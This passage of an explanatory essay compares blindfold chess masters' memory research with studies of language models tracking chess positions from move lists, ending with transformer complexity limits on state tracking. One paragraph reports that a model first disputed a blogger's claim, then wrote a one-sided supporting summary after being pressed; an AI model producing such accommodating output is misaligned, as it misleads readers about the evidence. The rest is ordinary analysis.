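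Players needed visuo-spatial working memory most while they were taking in the moves. A spatial task at that stage harmed their memory of the game, but when Saariluoma and his colleague Virpi Kalakoski later gave players a spatial task after the position was complete, it did not. Saariluoma thought the position was by then in long-term memory, where the task could not disturb it. The same explanation fits the earlier finding that counting backwards does so little damage to recall of a position seen on a board. Saariluoma also concluded that masters do better than weaker players because they have more knowledge in long-term memory, not because they are better at forming images.

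In 1997 Saariluoma and Kalakoski replaced the pieces on the screen with dots. The players could see where something had moved from and to, but not what it was. Coordinate notation, such as c4f7 from the short game earlier, gives the same information. Neither masters nor medium-class players did much worse with dots. If they knew that a bishop had been standing on c4, they didn't need to see it to know that a bishop had moved. This supports Binet's conclusion that the look of the pieces hardly matters.

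It also made no difference whether players heard or saw the moves, but swapping the two halves of the board badly harmed recall. Saariluoma and Kalakoski thought players needed time to match the rearranged patterns to chunks in long-term memory. Campitelli and Gobet agree, and the result fits Gobet and Simon's finding that players recalled mirrored positions less well. Weaker players improved when they had more time for each move but still did worse than strong players.

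Saariluoma and Kalakoski (1998), in *Apperception and imagery in blindfold chess*, found that players remembered pieces that mattered for the play much better than pieces that did not. This difference disappeared when players had to count the white and black pieces instead of finding White's best move, so what a player stores depends partly on the task. Players were also better at finding a winning combination when the surrounding pieces came from a real game than when they were random.

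In the same study, players had to imagine a block letter and work their way mentally around its corners. This task made them worse at solving chess problems but didn't impair their memory of a position they had already taken in. This suggests that long-term memory holds the position, while players try out moves in visuo-spatial working memory. A player can therefore know where every piece stands and still overlook something when looking ahead.

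Saariluoma and Kalakoski used several theories to explain their results, including chunking theory and long-term working memory. Campitelli and Gobet argue that template theory alone can explain most of the results. In their account, masters have templates in long-term memory for the positions they meet often, and these templates are linked by moves. The starting position is linked through e2e4 to a template for the position after that move, which is linked through c7c5 to another. In a familiar opening, a master hardly has to update anything, because each move leads to a position already in long-term memory. Recording a new detail in a template's slot takes about a quarter of a second. When the game reaches an unfamiliar position, the player has to update a mental image with each move, and that image fades quickly.

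Gobet was fitting his own theory to existing results. But the theory also predicts that players will lose track as a game gets further from the opening, and that weaker players will do so sooner, which could have turned out to be false.

### Following a game among irrelevant pieces

Campitelli and Gobet's own first experiment supports this. Eight masters and eight class A players from Argentina followed two grandmaster games on a screen. The screen showed each moving piece, outlined in green, for one second on its old square and two seconds on its new one. The players saw ten half-moves (moves by one side) of one game, then ten of the other, and so on. After 10, 30 and 50 half-moves, they had to rebuild both positions.

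Averaged across all players, 1.7 per cent of the pieces were misplaced after 10 half-moves, 15.5 per cent after 30 and 30.0 per cent after 50. Class A players deteriorated much more than masters. Over the whole experiment, masters misplaced 6.0 per cent of the pieces and class A players 25.5 per cent. At the end, the players had to replay each game from the beginning. Masters got 86.4 per cent of the moves right, and class A players 41.1 per cent.

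The experiment mainly tested whether irrelevant pieces would disturb the players. In one condition, the board was empty except for the moving piece. In another, the board showed the starting position throughout, and in a third, the 32 pieces of the starting position stood in the middle of the board. The irrelevant pieces made no significant difference to the error rate, which was 16.3 per cent on the empty board and 14.9 and 16.0 per cent on the other two.

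Either the players never looked at the irrelevant pieces, or they saw them and quickly learned to ignore them because they never changed. Campitelli and Gobet tested this in a second experiment, in which the irrelevant pieces came from another game with a similar opening. These pieces changed after every half-move in one condition and only after every ten in another. The task was much harder, and a class A player who tried it in advance could not do it, so the researchers recruited eight stronger masters and eight players from the next class down.

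This time the irrelevant pieces made players less accurate. The share of pieces they placed correctly was 14.5 percentage points lower when the background changed at every half-move than when the board was empty, and 17.3 points lower when it changed after every ten. The difference between the background that changed 50 times and the one that changed five times was not significant. Campitelli and Gobet conclude that players do take in what is on the board, and that they can filter out what stays the same but not what is new.

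They also sorted the mistakes by type, because different theories predict different ones. If players remembered a game as a collection of separate chunks, they should sometimes attach a chunk to the wrong game. If they used one template for each game, they should seldom mix up the games, but they might fail to update a template. Most often, players left a piece out or put one on a square where it had stood earlier in the same game. They less often included pieces from the other game or from the background.

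With an empty board, the masters in the second experiment did worse than those in the first, although they had higher ratings. Only the first group had to rebuild the positions after ten half-moves, and Campitelli and Gobet think this gave them extra time to study the position and fix it in long-term memory. The two groups were different people, so this is only a plausible explanation, but it suggests that stopping to restate the position can protect a player from later errors, which may matter for anyone designing a long task.

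### Do grandmasters play worse without a board?

A player who loses track of pieces in an experiment might still play well in a real game, where the moves make sense and the player has chosen half of them. In 2003 the psychologists Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst tested whether the world's best players play worse blindfolded, using games from the Monaco tournaments of 1993 to 1998. Twelve grandmasters took part each year, and each played every other player in one rapid game with sight of the position and one blindfold game. The six tournaments gave 396 pairs of games.

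The blindfold players looked at an empty board on a computer screen and typed in their moves. They had almost the same time as in the rapid games, about half an hour each, plus 10 seconds per move for typing. Using a chess program, Chabris and Hearst found 6.85 blunders per 1,000 moves in the rapid games and 7.63 in the blindfold games. That difference was not statistically significant, but the rapid games had significantly more errors than games at the normal slow pace. So having less time seemed to hurt the grandmasters' play more than not seeing the pieces.

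Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010), in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, reanalysed the same games with a stronger program, Rybka 3, and added the 2002 to 2007 tournaments. They counted a move as a blunder if it was at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice, a margin experts consider enough to win a game. They left out blunders that did not matter because the player was still at least three pawns ahead.

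| Analysis | Tournaments | Rapid: blunders per 1,000 moves | Blindfold: blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 1993–1998 | 6.85 | 7.63 |
| 2010 | 1993–1998 | 7.21 | 9.02 |
| 2010 | 2002–2007 | 5.84 | 8.42 |

Jeremic and colleagues found that in the earlier tournaments, grandmasters made significantly more blunders per move in blindfold games than in rapid games, but not significantly more per game, as blindfold games were shorter. In the later tournaments, both differences were significant. By then the grandmasters had improved at rapid chess but had not got worse at blindfold chess. They may have improved because the World Chess Federation shortened the time limits in most tournaments from 2000, which gave them more practice at playing fast.

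Jeremic and colleagues make the stronger case. A weaker program could easily fail to detect a real drop in play, and the later games show one plainly. They admit that the blindfold game always came first in 2006 and 2007 but not in the earlier tournaments, and that tiredness or practice may have affected the second game. Even so, the drop is small. In their figures, grandmasters blundered between a quarter and a half more often without a board, but still in fewer than one move in a hundred. Some of the extra blunders may also have been bad choices rather than failures to track the position.

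### How masters lose the position and get it back

Eliot Hearst and John Knott collected masters' accounts of their errors in a book on the history and psychology of blindfold chess. One kind of error comes from looking ahead. A player imagines a series of future positions and then has to return to the present one without a board to look at. The grandmaster Reuben Fine wrote that this creates a slight tendency to confuse the present position with an earlier or later one, such as thinking that a pawn is on a2 when it is on a3. Such a pawn move is easy to forget because it captures nothing and changes little else. Players in Campitelli and Gobet's second experiment made similar mistakes, often putting a piece back on a square it had left.

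According to the grandmaster Sergio Mariotti, a player who finds a fault in their analysis and has to start again may no longer know exactly where some of the pieces stand. The player can recover the position by mentally replaying the game from the first move. This works only because masters remember the moves as well as the position. Fine reported that blindfold players can commonly recite every game at the end of an exhibition. Binet found that players memorise a game as a sequence of moves rather than as an image of its final position, according to *Development and validation of the scale of aesthetics and creativity in chess* (Scherbakova, Engelhard and Bahar, 2025).

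A game of 40 moves has 80 positions. Fine argued that a player can remember them because only one or two pieces change places at a time and moves belong together in themes, so five or six key phrases might be enough for the whole game. Aron Nimzowitsch described a ten-move combination as only three moves long, because he thought of it as three sequences. The pawns and kings also tend to stay put for long periods and give a game its character. When researchers in Yugoslavia tested recall of positions in the 1970s, players remembered the squares of the kings most accurately and those of the pawns next.

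Occasionally a master finds a way to check the real board, although blindfold players are supposed to manage without this kind of help. During his 45-board record, Najdorf lost track of a critical piece a few times and, according to Erich Eliskases, used misdirection to get someone to reveal where it stood.

Someone playing many boards can also confuse one game with another, especially at the start, when all the positions are the same. Johannes Zukertort, who played 16 games at once in 1876, said that the beginning was harder than the end for this reason. Most players since about 1900 have planned their openings in advance so that the boards soon look different, and some even play an inferior move to achieve this. Lang played Black on every fifth board, and Gareyev on every second one. Koltanowski sometimes had his opponents' moves called out in one notation on some boards and in a different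 notation on the others.

Gareyev also gives each game a mental label at the start. In many exhibitions he has his opponents call out their own moves, because a distinctive voice, such as a raspy one, can remind him which opening he is playing against that person. He usually answers quickly, then pauses before the next board, typically for 20 seconds and sometimes for two minutes, to fix the position in his mind and prepare for what may come next. In some earlier exhibitions he reduced the load further by starting the games in waves. In Hawaii he began with 10 opponents, added 10 more after an hour and a half, and added the last 7 an hour later. Knott does not regard such an event as truly simultaneous, because many of the first games are nearly over when the last ones begin.

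Some errors occur because the player mishears a move. The letters b and d sound alike, so a player may hear that a knight has gone to b5 when it has gone to d5, and then accurately remember the wrong position. One of Gareyev's opponents in the 48-board exhibition thought most of his mistakes in such events came from misheard moves. To guard against this, Gareyev prefers to announce both the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. The extra square helps him recall which game it is, and it exposes some mistakes because a legal move must connect the two squares.

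Dr H. Vogler published a less successful system for blindfold play in 1919. The player was to divide the board into blocks of four squares, turn the arrangement of pieces in each block into a nonsense syllable, and repeat the syllables for the whole board after every move. Knott points out that this takes more effort than ordinary blindfold play, and the syllables did not record the colour or type of a piece. Masters who restate a position do so when they need to, and in terms that mean something to them.

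### Why the comparison is with trained players

Restating a position in meaningful terms requires chess knowledge. A beginner who has learned the notation can describe a few moves without a board, but Knott says this is not enough to play a game. Even Class A players, who are strong amateurs, lost more than half of the moves in Campitelli and Gobet's first experiment.

Masters seem to differ from beginners in their knowledge of chess rather than in having an exceptional memory. Knott cites the professors Djakow, Petrowski and Rudik, who studied some of the competitors in the 1925 Moscow tournament and concluded that masters' memory was better than average only for chess material. Hearst writes that Claparède's results with Alekhine agree with other research on blindfold champions. A few players, such as Harry Pillsbury, also did very well on memory tasks unrelated to chess, but Hearst believes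 they had spent considerable time mastering general memory systems.

Most people cannot play blindfold chess, so it would be misleading to say that AI agents fail at something people can do. The fair comparison is with experts who have trained for years on one game whose rules never change. Alekhine's memory for words and objects was ordinary, and these studies give no reason to think he would have been unusually good at keeping track of a folder of files.

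## Language models playing chess without seeing the board

Researchers have put language models in roughly the position of a blindfold player at least twice, with very different results. In ChessArena, the 2025 test that compared play with and without a visible board, two reasoning models almost never managed to write down where the pieces stood. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), from the Japanese company Sakana AI, contains four complete games that the company's system, Fugu, won without seeing a board. One opponent was a chess engine set to a rating of about 2100, roughly 100 points below master level.

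Some of the gap arises because ChessArena tested models from 2025, while Fugu draws on models from 2026. The tasks also differed. Writing down a whole position is much harder than finding one legal move, which a model can often do while keeping track of very little of the board.

### Rebuilding the board from the moves

In ChessArena's Blindfold mode, the model reads the game as a conversation. Its own earlier moves appear as its replies, and each user message gives only the opponent's latest move, such as b7c7. Liu and colleagues picked 100 of these conversations at random and asked two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, to reconstruct the position. DeepSeek-R1 was right in 5 per cent of cases and Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking in 1 per cent. With so few samples, the difference between the two could easily be chance.

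The scoring may have understated how well the models tracked the pieces. Liu and colleagues do not state their scoring rule, but they mention that many answers had the wrong number at the end of the FEN line, where the notation counts the moves. In the six-move game from the first section, the line ends in "0 4". A model that wrote "0 3" and got everything else right would have miscounted the moves but placed every piece correctly. A test that accepts only a perfect line would still fail it. The 5 and 1 per cent are therefore best read as lower bounds on how often the models had the pieces right.

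The models may also have reached their output limit. Liu and colleagues let reasoning models write at most 16,384 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A model that wrote out all 64 squares after each of 90 half-moves, at one or two tokens per square, would use about 6,000 to 12,000 tokens, not counting any reasoning about which piece moved. Liu and colleagues do not report how many answers hit the limit.

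One transcript shows a failure that has little to do with chess. In a conversation of more than 80 turns, Doubao tried to list the moves of each white piece. It followed a knight from g1 to f3, g5, f7 and h8, then repeated the moves back to f7 and h8 over and over. It never worked out the position or chose a move. The masters describe nothing like this in their accounts of their own errors.

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that does not write long reasoning before answering, got the same conversation and immediately answered h3e6. Its previous move had been f1h3, so it moved the same piece again. This takes very little knowledge of the board. A piece that has just gone from f1 to h3 must be a bishop or a queen. It is still on h3 unless the opponent has just captured it, and another diagonal move from there has a good chance of being legal. Liu and colleagues call this behaviour lazy and saw it in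 two other models that do not reason at length.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet named a few pieces it was sure of, including a bishop on h3, a rook or queen on e7 and the black king on a6, and treated the rest as uncertain. Liu and colleagues think it was genuinely reconstructing the board. But it confused two white pieces that had stood on e7, treating them as one. The first had moved from e7 to c7, where the black king captured it, and the second had then moved from e8 to e7. Claude was still right that White had a piece on e7, and the move it chose, e7a7, may well have been legal.

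Doubao rebuilt 1 per cent of the positions, but in the main test, which drew on the same set of games, it played a legal move from 43.6 per cent of positions. This is partly because a legal move depends on one piece and the squares it passes through, so a player can find one even when they have most of the board wrong.

### Scoring a position by the moves it allows

In 2025, Harang and colleagues proposed a more informative way to score a predicted position. They compare the legal moves it allows with those the true position allows. The method needs only the model's answer, whereas some studies look for board positions inside a network.

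The six-move game shows how this works. White has 25 legal moves in the final position. The table compares three wrong versions of it.

| Error in the predicted position | Squares wrong | Legal moves kept | Illegal moves added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move number is 3 instead of 4 | 0 of 64 | 25 of 25 | 0 |
| Black's pawn is on a6 instead of a7 | 2 of 64 | 25 of 25 | 0 |
| White's pawn is on e2 instead of e4 | 2 of 64 | 19 of 25 | 2 |

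A perfect-match test fails all three, and a square-by-square test gives the second and third the same score, 97 per cent. Counting legal moves picks out the error that would damage White's play. A pawn wrongly left on e2 blocks the queen, the king and a knight, so White loses six legal moves and gains two illegal ones.

The misplaced black pawn shows that a single comparison can miss an error that matters one move later. The error has no effect while White is to move, but on Black's turn the player would try to move a pawn from a square that has none. The method therefore works best when applied at many points in a game. It would also have been a good check on ChessArena's reconstruction test, because it would have distinguished answers with a wrong move number from those with a wrong board.

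### Lost positions and illegal moves

ChessArena's main test can partly distinguish losing track of the position from failing to apply the rules. The table shows the percentage of each model's moves that were legal when the models played from the same 1,000 positions without a list of legal moves to choose from. The first four models are reasoning models.

| Model | Position shown as FEN | Moves only |
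|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0 | 86.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 90.7 | 43.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5 | 44.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6 | 72.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.2 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.7 | 66.0 |

All four reasoning models did worse without the board, by 11 to 47 percentage points. They could usually find a legal move when they were given the position, so most of their trouble in Blindfold mode came from not having it.

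GPT-4.1 had a different problem. It could usually identify the pieces on the board but had trouble working out their legal moves. It did no better when given the position than when given the moves alone. In a further run, Liu and colleagues gave it the position without any earlier moves, and 68.4 per cent of its moves were legal. Adding a list of legal moves raised the figure to 98.2 per cent. In another test, it correctly named the piece on a given square 98 per cent of the time, but only 89 per cent of the moves it then listed for that piece were legal.

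The last three models in the table did better without the board, perhaps because the conversation shows which piece they moved last and they can move it again, as GPT-4.1 did with h3e6. A FEN line doesn't show the last piece moved. It is unlikely that these models followed the game so well that seeing the position made them do worse. Since a model can find a legal move by reusing its last piece, a legal move in Blindfold mode is weak evidence that it has tracked the game.

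Doubao's legal moves came after an average of 70 turns of conversation, and its illegal moves after 112. For o3, the averages were 88 and 129, but for GPT-4.1 both were 94. A longer game has more changes to follow, which should hurt a model that tries to follow them all but not one that looks only at the last few moves.

In ChessArena's full games, most of them played with the board in view, illegal moves fell from 5.4 per cent of attempts in the first 40 moves to less than 2 per cent after move 80. Endgames have fewer pieces and fewer ways to go wrong, so the reasoning models must have had trouble with the long history rather than with harder positions.

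Liu and colleagues also ran both versions of the test with a list of legal moves, so the effect of hiding the board should appear in the quality of the moves. o3 chose one of a chess engine's three best moves 58.7 per cent of the time with the board in view and 46.9 per cent without it. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 32.7 to 22.7 per cent, not far above the 14.8 per cent for a player who picks legal moves at random. These drops probably understate the effect of hiding the board, because a list of legal moves shows where many of the player's own pieces stand.

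A list of legal moves can also change how a model chooses its move. Liu and colleagues found that some models stopped reasoning when given one. In one position, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B picked a pawn move from the list without comment. Without the list, it compared several candidates and chose a better move with its bishop. GPT-4.1 played far more legal moves with the list but no more good ones, choosing one of the engine's top three 25.0 per cent of the time with the list and 28.4 per cent without it. A higher legal-move rate with a list therefore shows that the model had trouble producing legal moves, but not that it had lost track of the position.

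In 2025, one model could already get through whole games without seeing the board. In ChessArena's competition, o3 played 16 Blindfold games without a list of legal moves and won them all, though 15 of the wins came because the opponent repeatedly failed to produce a legal move. Doubao played 24 games under the same conditions and lost 23.

### Fugu's four games

Sakana AI gave each player a fixed opening of six to nine moves in coordinate notation. After that, each message contained only the opponent's latest move. The players had no board, FEN line, list of legal moves or tools. Each game ran in one continuous session, so the earlier moves stayed in the conversation, although Sakana AI describes this as playing from memory. ChessArena's Blindfold mode also kept the earlier moves in the conversation.

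Fugu uses a small model to read each request and pass it to one of several large models from other companies, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Sakana AI also used these three models as Fugu's opponents, under the names Model A, B and C. So in three of the four games, some of Fugu's moves may have come from the model it was playing against. Sakana AI does not report which model made which move.

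The fourth opponent was Stockfish, a leading chess engine, set to play below full strength. After the openings, Fugu played 82 moves across the four games, all of them legal. According to Sakana AI's analysis, it made no blunders or lesser mistakes, only a few inaccuracies. Its moves lost an average of 18 to 30 hundredths of a pawn, depending on the game, compared with the engine's choices, while its opponents' moves lost 46 to 72.

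The end of the game against Stockfish shows some of what Fugu had to know. On move 26 it sacrificed a rook on h8, forcing the black king to capture it. Fugu then moved its queen from d2 to h2 with check and gave checkmate on h7 a move later. This worked only because the squares between d2 and h2 were empty and a white pawn on g6 protected the queen on h7. That pawn had started on h2 and changed files by capturing a pawn on g5. A player that had lost track of the pawn would have had no reason to sacrifice the rook.

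One of the opponents' errors looks like a failure of tracking. Model A's queen was attacking a bishop on a3. Fugu moved the bishop to c5, but Model A still moved its queen to a3, and the bishop went back and captured it. The queen move would have made good sense if the bishop had still been on a3. The strong players in Campitelli and Gobet's experiments often made a similar mistake, putting a piece back on a square it had left. But Model A may have known where the bishop was and chosen a bad move, and nobody can tell without seeing its reasoning.

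Sakana AI says that it selected these games as illustrations and that they give no win rate. How much the selection matters depends on how good the player is. If each move has the same independent chance of being legal, a player with o3's Blindfold rate of 86.9 per cent would get through 16 moves, the length of Fugu's shortest game, about once in nine attempts. It would get through 28, the length of the longest of the four, about once in 50. A company with such a player could find a few games without illegal moves by running enough of them. At Doubao's rate, a player would get through even the shortest game only about once in 600,000 attempts. The games therefore show that a 2026 system can follow a whole game well enough to win it, but not how often it does so.

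The finding of "no blunders" may also depend on how far ahead the engine searched. Sakana AI checked the games with Stockfish looking 8 half-moves ahead, while Liu and colleagues set it to 20. A shallow search can miss errors whose consequences come later. Similarly, analysis of the Monaco blindfold tournaments with a stronger program revealed a drop in the grandmasters' play that a weaker one had not clearly shown.

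### Did hidden reasoning serve as a scratchpad?

Sakana AI presents the games as a test of whether a model can calculate accurately for a long time without an external record of the state. The messages contained no such record, but the large models that Fugu calls on can write a long chain of reasoning, unseen by the opponent, before they answer. In its other comparisons, Sakana AI ran them at high or maximum reasoning effort. The rules of the chess test did not forbid a model from writing out the full board in its reasoning before every move.

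Sakana AI doesn't publish this reasoning or discuss whether it served as a scratchpad. It probably did, because reasoning models in ChessArena's transcripts tried to use their reasoning that way when they had only the moves. If Fugu's models did the same, their success shows that they can work out a position accurately from a list of moves when they write down their working, but not that they can hold a position in mind without writing anything down, as a blindfold master does.

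Fugu can pass each message to a different model, and a model that takes over in the middle of a game has not worked on the earlier positions. It would presumably have to rebuild the board from the list of moves. Fugu might therefore have won by reconstructing the position many times, without any model keeping track of it between moves.

An experimenter could settle much of this by running the same games with written reasoning switched off, or by keeping the reasoning and checking whether the model writes out the board in it. ChessArena's Bullet mode forbids reasoning but shows the model the position, so its results are little evidence of how well a model can track a game without written reasoning.

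### What LLM Chess and ChessBench measure

Two other chess tests often come up in arguments about whether language models can keep track of a board. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models, most of them in 30 games each against an opponent that moves at random. The model starts each turn in a new conversation with no record of earlier moves. It can request the current board, request a list of legal moves, or make a move.

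A model in this test never has to work out the position from the history, so its failures cannot come from losing track of the game. Models without long reasoning still lost 71.9 per cent of their games through errors in following instructions, such as repeatedly giving an invalid command, and won 0.7 per cent. Reasoning models lost 24.4 per cent this way and won 45.4 per cent. Only o3, at its medium setting, won every game.

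Kolasani and colleagues also changed the information available to two of the models. They gave one point for a win and half a point for a draw, and reported the total as a percentage of the maximum.

| What the model could see | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Board and legal moves on request | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Board on request, no legal moves | 36.7 | 86.7 |
| Standard test plus earlier moves | 75.0 | 76.7 |
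| Board and legal moves always in the prompt | 71.7 | 96.7 |

Withholding the legal moves hurt xAI's Grok 3 Mini badly and seemed to help OpenAI's o4-mini. Each setting had 30 games, so one extra win adds 3.3 points, and o4-mini's gain from seeing earlier moves amounts to a single game. The clearest gain came when the prompt included everything, so o4-mini didn't have to request it. Some of the apparent weakness at chess in this test comes from difficulty using tools.

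ChessBench is a public leaderboard with separate scores for playing strength, accuracy and what it calls coherence. The scores here come from *ChessBench* (2026), a summary that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 wrote for a blog post, not a publication of the leaderboard. The blogger, jonathan (2026), reports in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* that Claude at first disputed the post's central claim and wrote the summary after being pressed to support it, so it is better to treat the summary as one side of an argument.

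It defines coherence as the product of two fractions:

$$\text{coherence} = \frac{\text{legal moves}}{\text{all moves}} \times \frac{\text{games with no illegal move}}{\text{all games}}$$

In July 2026 GPT-5.4 had the highest score, 0.915, followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.890 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.810. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.764. Since neither fraction can exceed 1, GPT-5.4 made an illegal move in at most 8.5 per cent of its games. According to the summary, this proves that even the best models do not keep an adequate picture of the board.

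The error rate is much lower per move than per game. If a model makes 40 moves per game and at most one of them is illegal, a coherence of 0.915 means roughly one illegal move in 500, and 0.764 means about one in 170. These models may well lose track of the board now and then, but the vast majority of their moves are legal.

The models' weak play, which is also attributed in the summary to losing track of the board, must have other causes as well, because some models that made more illegal moves were stronger players. GPT-5.4 ranked first for coherence but fourth for strength, with a rating of 1029. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first for strength, with a rating of 1149, and third for coherence. Two smaller Gemini models were among the five strongest but not among the five most coherent.

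Giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8 to 73 per cent, which the summary calls its decisive evidence. ChessArena's results make this evidence less conclusive, because GPT-4.1 also improved sharply with a list even though it was given the full position. Such a jump can therefore happen when a model has not lost track of the position. The summary later says that the result may reflect trouble working out legal moves, but it does not explain why more than a quarter of Opus's moves were still illegal with the list.

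The summary doesn't state whether the models see a board, the earlier moves or both. Coherence measures how well they apply the rules if they see a board, but it also measures how well they keep track of the position if they see only the moves. One can't tell from the score alone whether a model misapplied the rules or lost track of the position.

### Is a model with the full move list playing blindfold?

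Chess historians reject János Flesch's 52-board record partly because he reportedly consulted scoresheets. By that standard, neither ChessArena nor Sakana AI tested blindfold chess, since their models could look back at any earlier move, which is a large advantage in a test of memory.

The comparison can be unfair to the models as well as to the masters, because the models may have had more work to do. A master who knows the current position only has to add the latest move, which takes about 80 updates over a game of 40 moves by each side. If a player with Black instead rebuilt the board from the starting position before each move, that would take 1 update before the first move, 3 before the second and 79 before the last, or 1,600 in all. Masters replay a game from the beginning only when they have lost the position. It is not known how far a language model starts again at each turn, because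 it may reuse some of its internal work on the earlier moves.

Coordinate notation may also put models at a disadvantage, since most written chess names the piece and marks captures. When Liu and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 the position and the earlier moves, 70.2 per cent of the moves it played were legal if the earlier moves were in coordinate notation, and 75.4 per cent if they were in the usual notation. By contrast, Saariluoma and Kalakoski's masters did about as well with dots as with pieces.

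*A Harness for LLM Chess*, a post on the chess site Lichess, argues that language models play terribly mostly because people prompt them badly, and describes a program built to supply memory and enforce legal moves. Such a program may well improve a model's play, but a model that receives the current position from a program no longer has to track it.

There is also disagreement about which people to compare the models with. According to the ChessBench summary, anyone who has learned the rules plays almost no illegal moves. It cites no study for this, though the claim is plausible for people who are looking at a board. It would be a fair standard for GPT-4.1 when the model was given the position and still played an illegal move about 30 per cent of the time, but a model given only the moves should be compared with trained blindfold players.

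Trained blindfold players make mistakes too. In Campitelli and Gobet's first experiment, masters misplaced 6.0 per cent of the pieces and class A players 25.5 per cent. If errors were independent on a board of 28 pieces, masters would get the whole board right only about 18 per cent of the time, and class A players almost never. Errors tend to cluster, so the true share was probably higher. The players were also following two strangers' games at once, which is an unusual task. Even so, an all-or-nothing test like ChessArena's would give some strong human players scores almost as low as DeepSeek-R1's. A fair test would give people and models the same games and count the misplaced pieces, which neither Liu and colleagues nor Sakana AI did.

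## Tracking shuffled objects: what a transformer can compute

Chess has so many rules and positions that it is hard to prove anything about how a language model follows a game. Theorists therefore prefer a simpler task. Five objects stand in a row, someone swaps them two at a time, and a player who hears only the list of swaps has to give the final order. There are just 120 possible orders, and every swap is legal. Mathematicians call the set of all rearrangements of five objects the symmetric group $S_5$, and they call the task of combining a list of rearrangements into one the word problem for $S_5$.

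Most current language models are transformers, and there are strong reasons to think that a transformer can't solve this task for lists of every length unless it writes something down along the way.

### Two ways to follow four swaps

Suppose that places 1 to 5 hold the objects A, B, C, D and E, and that the list has four swaps. The numbers refer to places, so "1 and 3" exchanges whatever stands in places 1 and 3 at that moment. A player can apply the swaps one at a time:

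| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 2 and 4 | C D E B A |
| 4 and 5 | C D E A B |

Blindfold chess players work roughly like this. They only have to keep the current order in mind, but each line of the table depends on the line before it, so 1,000 swaps take 1,000 steps. Helpers wouldn't make this faster, because each would have to wait for the one before.

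Helpers are useful if they combine neighbouring swaps first. One of them takes the first two swaps and works out where they move an object from each place. An object in place 1 goes to 3 and then to 5, one in place 3 goes to 1, and one in place 5 goes to 3. A second helper does the same for the last two swaps without waiting, because the result does not depend on which objects stand where. Then one of them puts the two results together:

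| From place | First two swaps move it to | Last two swaps move it to | All four move it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

To fill in the first row of the last column, the helper sees that the first pair takes an object from place 1 to place 5 and the second pair takes an object from place 5 to place 4, so A ends in place 4. In the other rows, B ends in place 5, C in place 1, D in place 2 and E in place 3, which gives C D E A B again.

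Four swaps took two rounds of combining, and eight would take three. A list of $n$ swaps takes $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ rounds, which is 10 for 1,000 swaps and 16 for 64,000. The helpers do at least as much work in total as the single player, but they do most of it at the same time.

### Why a fixed number of layers is probably not enough

A transformer passes the whole list through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes every position in parallel, and an operation called attention lets each position draw on information from earlier ones. A longer list adds positions but not layers. The rounds of combining have to happen one after another, so a long enough list will need more rounds than the network's layers can carry out.

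Some tasks have a shortcut that avoids the rounds. If a list tells the player when to flip a light switch, the final state depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even, so the player only has to count them. With five objects, the order of the swaps also matters. Swapping 3 and 5 before 1 and 3 would have given E B A D C after two swaps instead of C B E D A. Order matters with three or four objects as well, but mathematicians can break those rearrangements down into stages that each amount to a kind of counting. Five is the smallest number of objects for which this is impossible.

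To find out whether some other shortcut exists, theorists compare networks with circuits of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of the input's length. These circuits may use threshold gates, which switch on when at least $k$ of their inputs are on. Circuits for the class NC¹ use gates with at most two inputs, but their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Combining swaps in rounds needs only logarithmic depth, so the word problem of $S_5$ is in NC¹.

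William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that transformers can only solve problems in TC⁰, the class that threshold circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. David Barrington had proved in 1989 that the word problem of $S_5$, the task of finding the combined effect of a list of rearrangements of five objects, is as hard as any problem in NC¹, because a very simple procedure can turn any of them into such a list. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that if TC⁰ circuits could correctly combine lists of every length, even lists containing only rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, they could solve every problem in NC¹. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five objects through lists of every length in one pass.

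Nobody seems to have proved this conjecture yet, although AI systems have recently settled other old questions in the field. In November 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that the classes VP and VNP differ, which settles an algebraic version of the P versus NP question. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), calls it the year's most important result in computational complexity, but adds that it gives no technique for separating traditional classes, which include TC⁰ and NC¹. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, from the same month, still has to assume that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

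The conjecture is needed only because Merrill and Sabharwal let the numbers inside the network become slightly more precise as the input gets longer. Real computers use a fixed number of bits. For that case, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* cites proofs that transformers can solve at most the "aperiodic" problems, in which repeating an action eventually stops making a difference. Setting a variable to 4 a second time changes nothing, whereas swapping the same two objects changes their order every time. A fixed-precision transformer therefore can't solve the five-object task, whether or not the conjecture is true. However, such a transformer also can't take an equal average over an arbitrarily long text, so it may be less capable than real networks are on texts of ordinary length.

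Neither version sets a limit at any particular length. If a network needed two layers for each round, 60 layers would be enough for about a billion swaps. So when a model goes wrong after a hundred swaps, it is more likely that training did not teach it a good method than that none exists.

### From five objects to a chessboard

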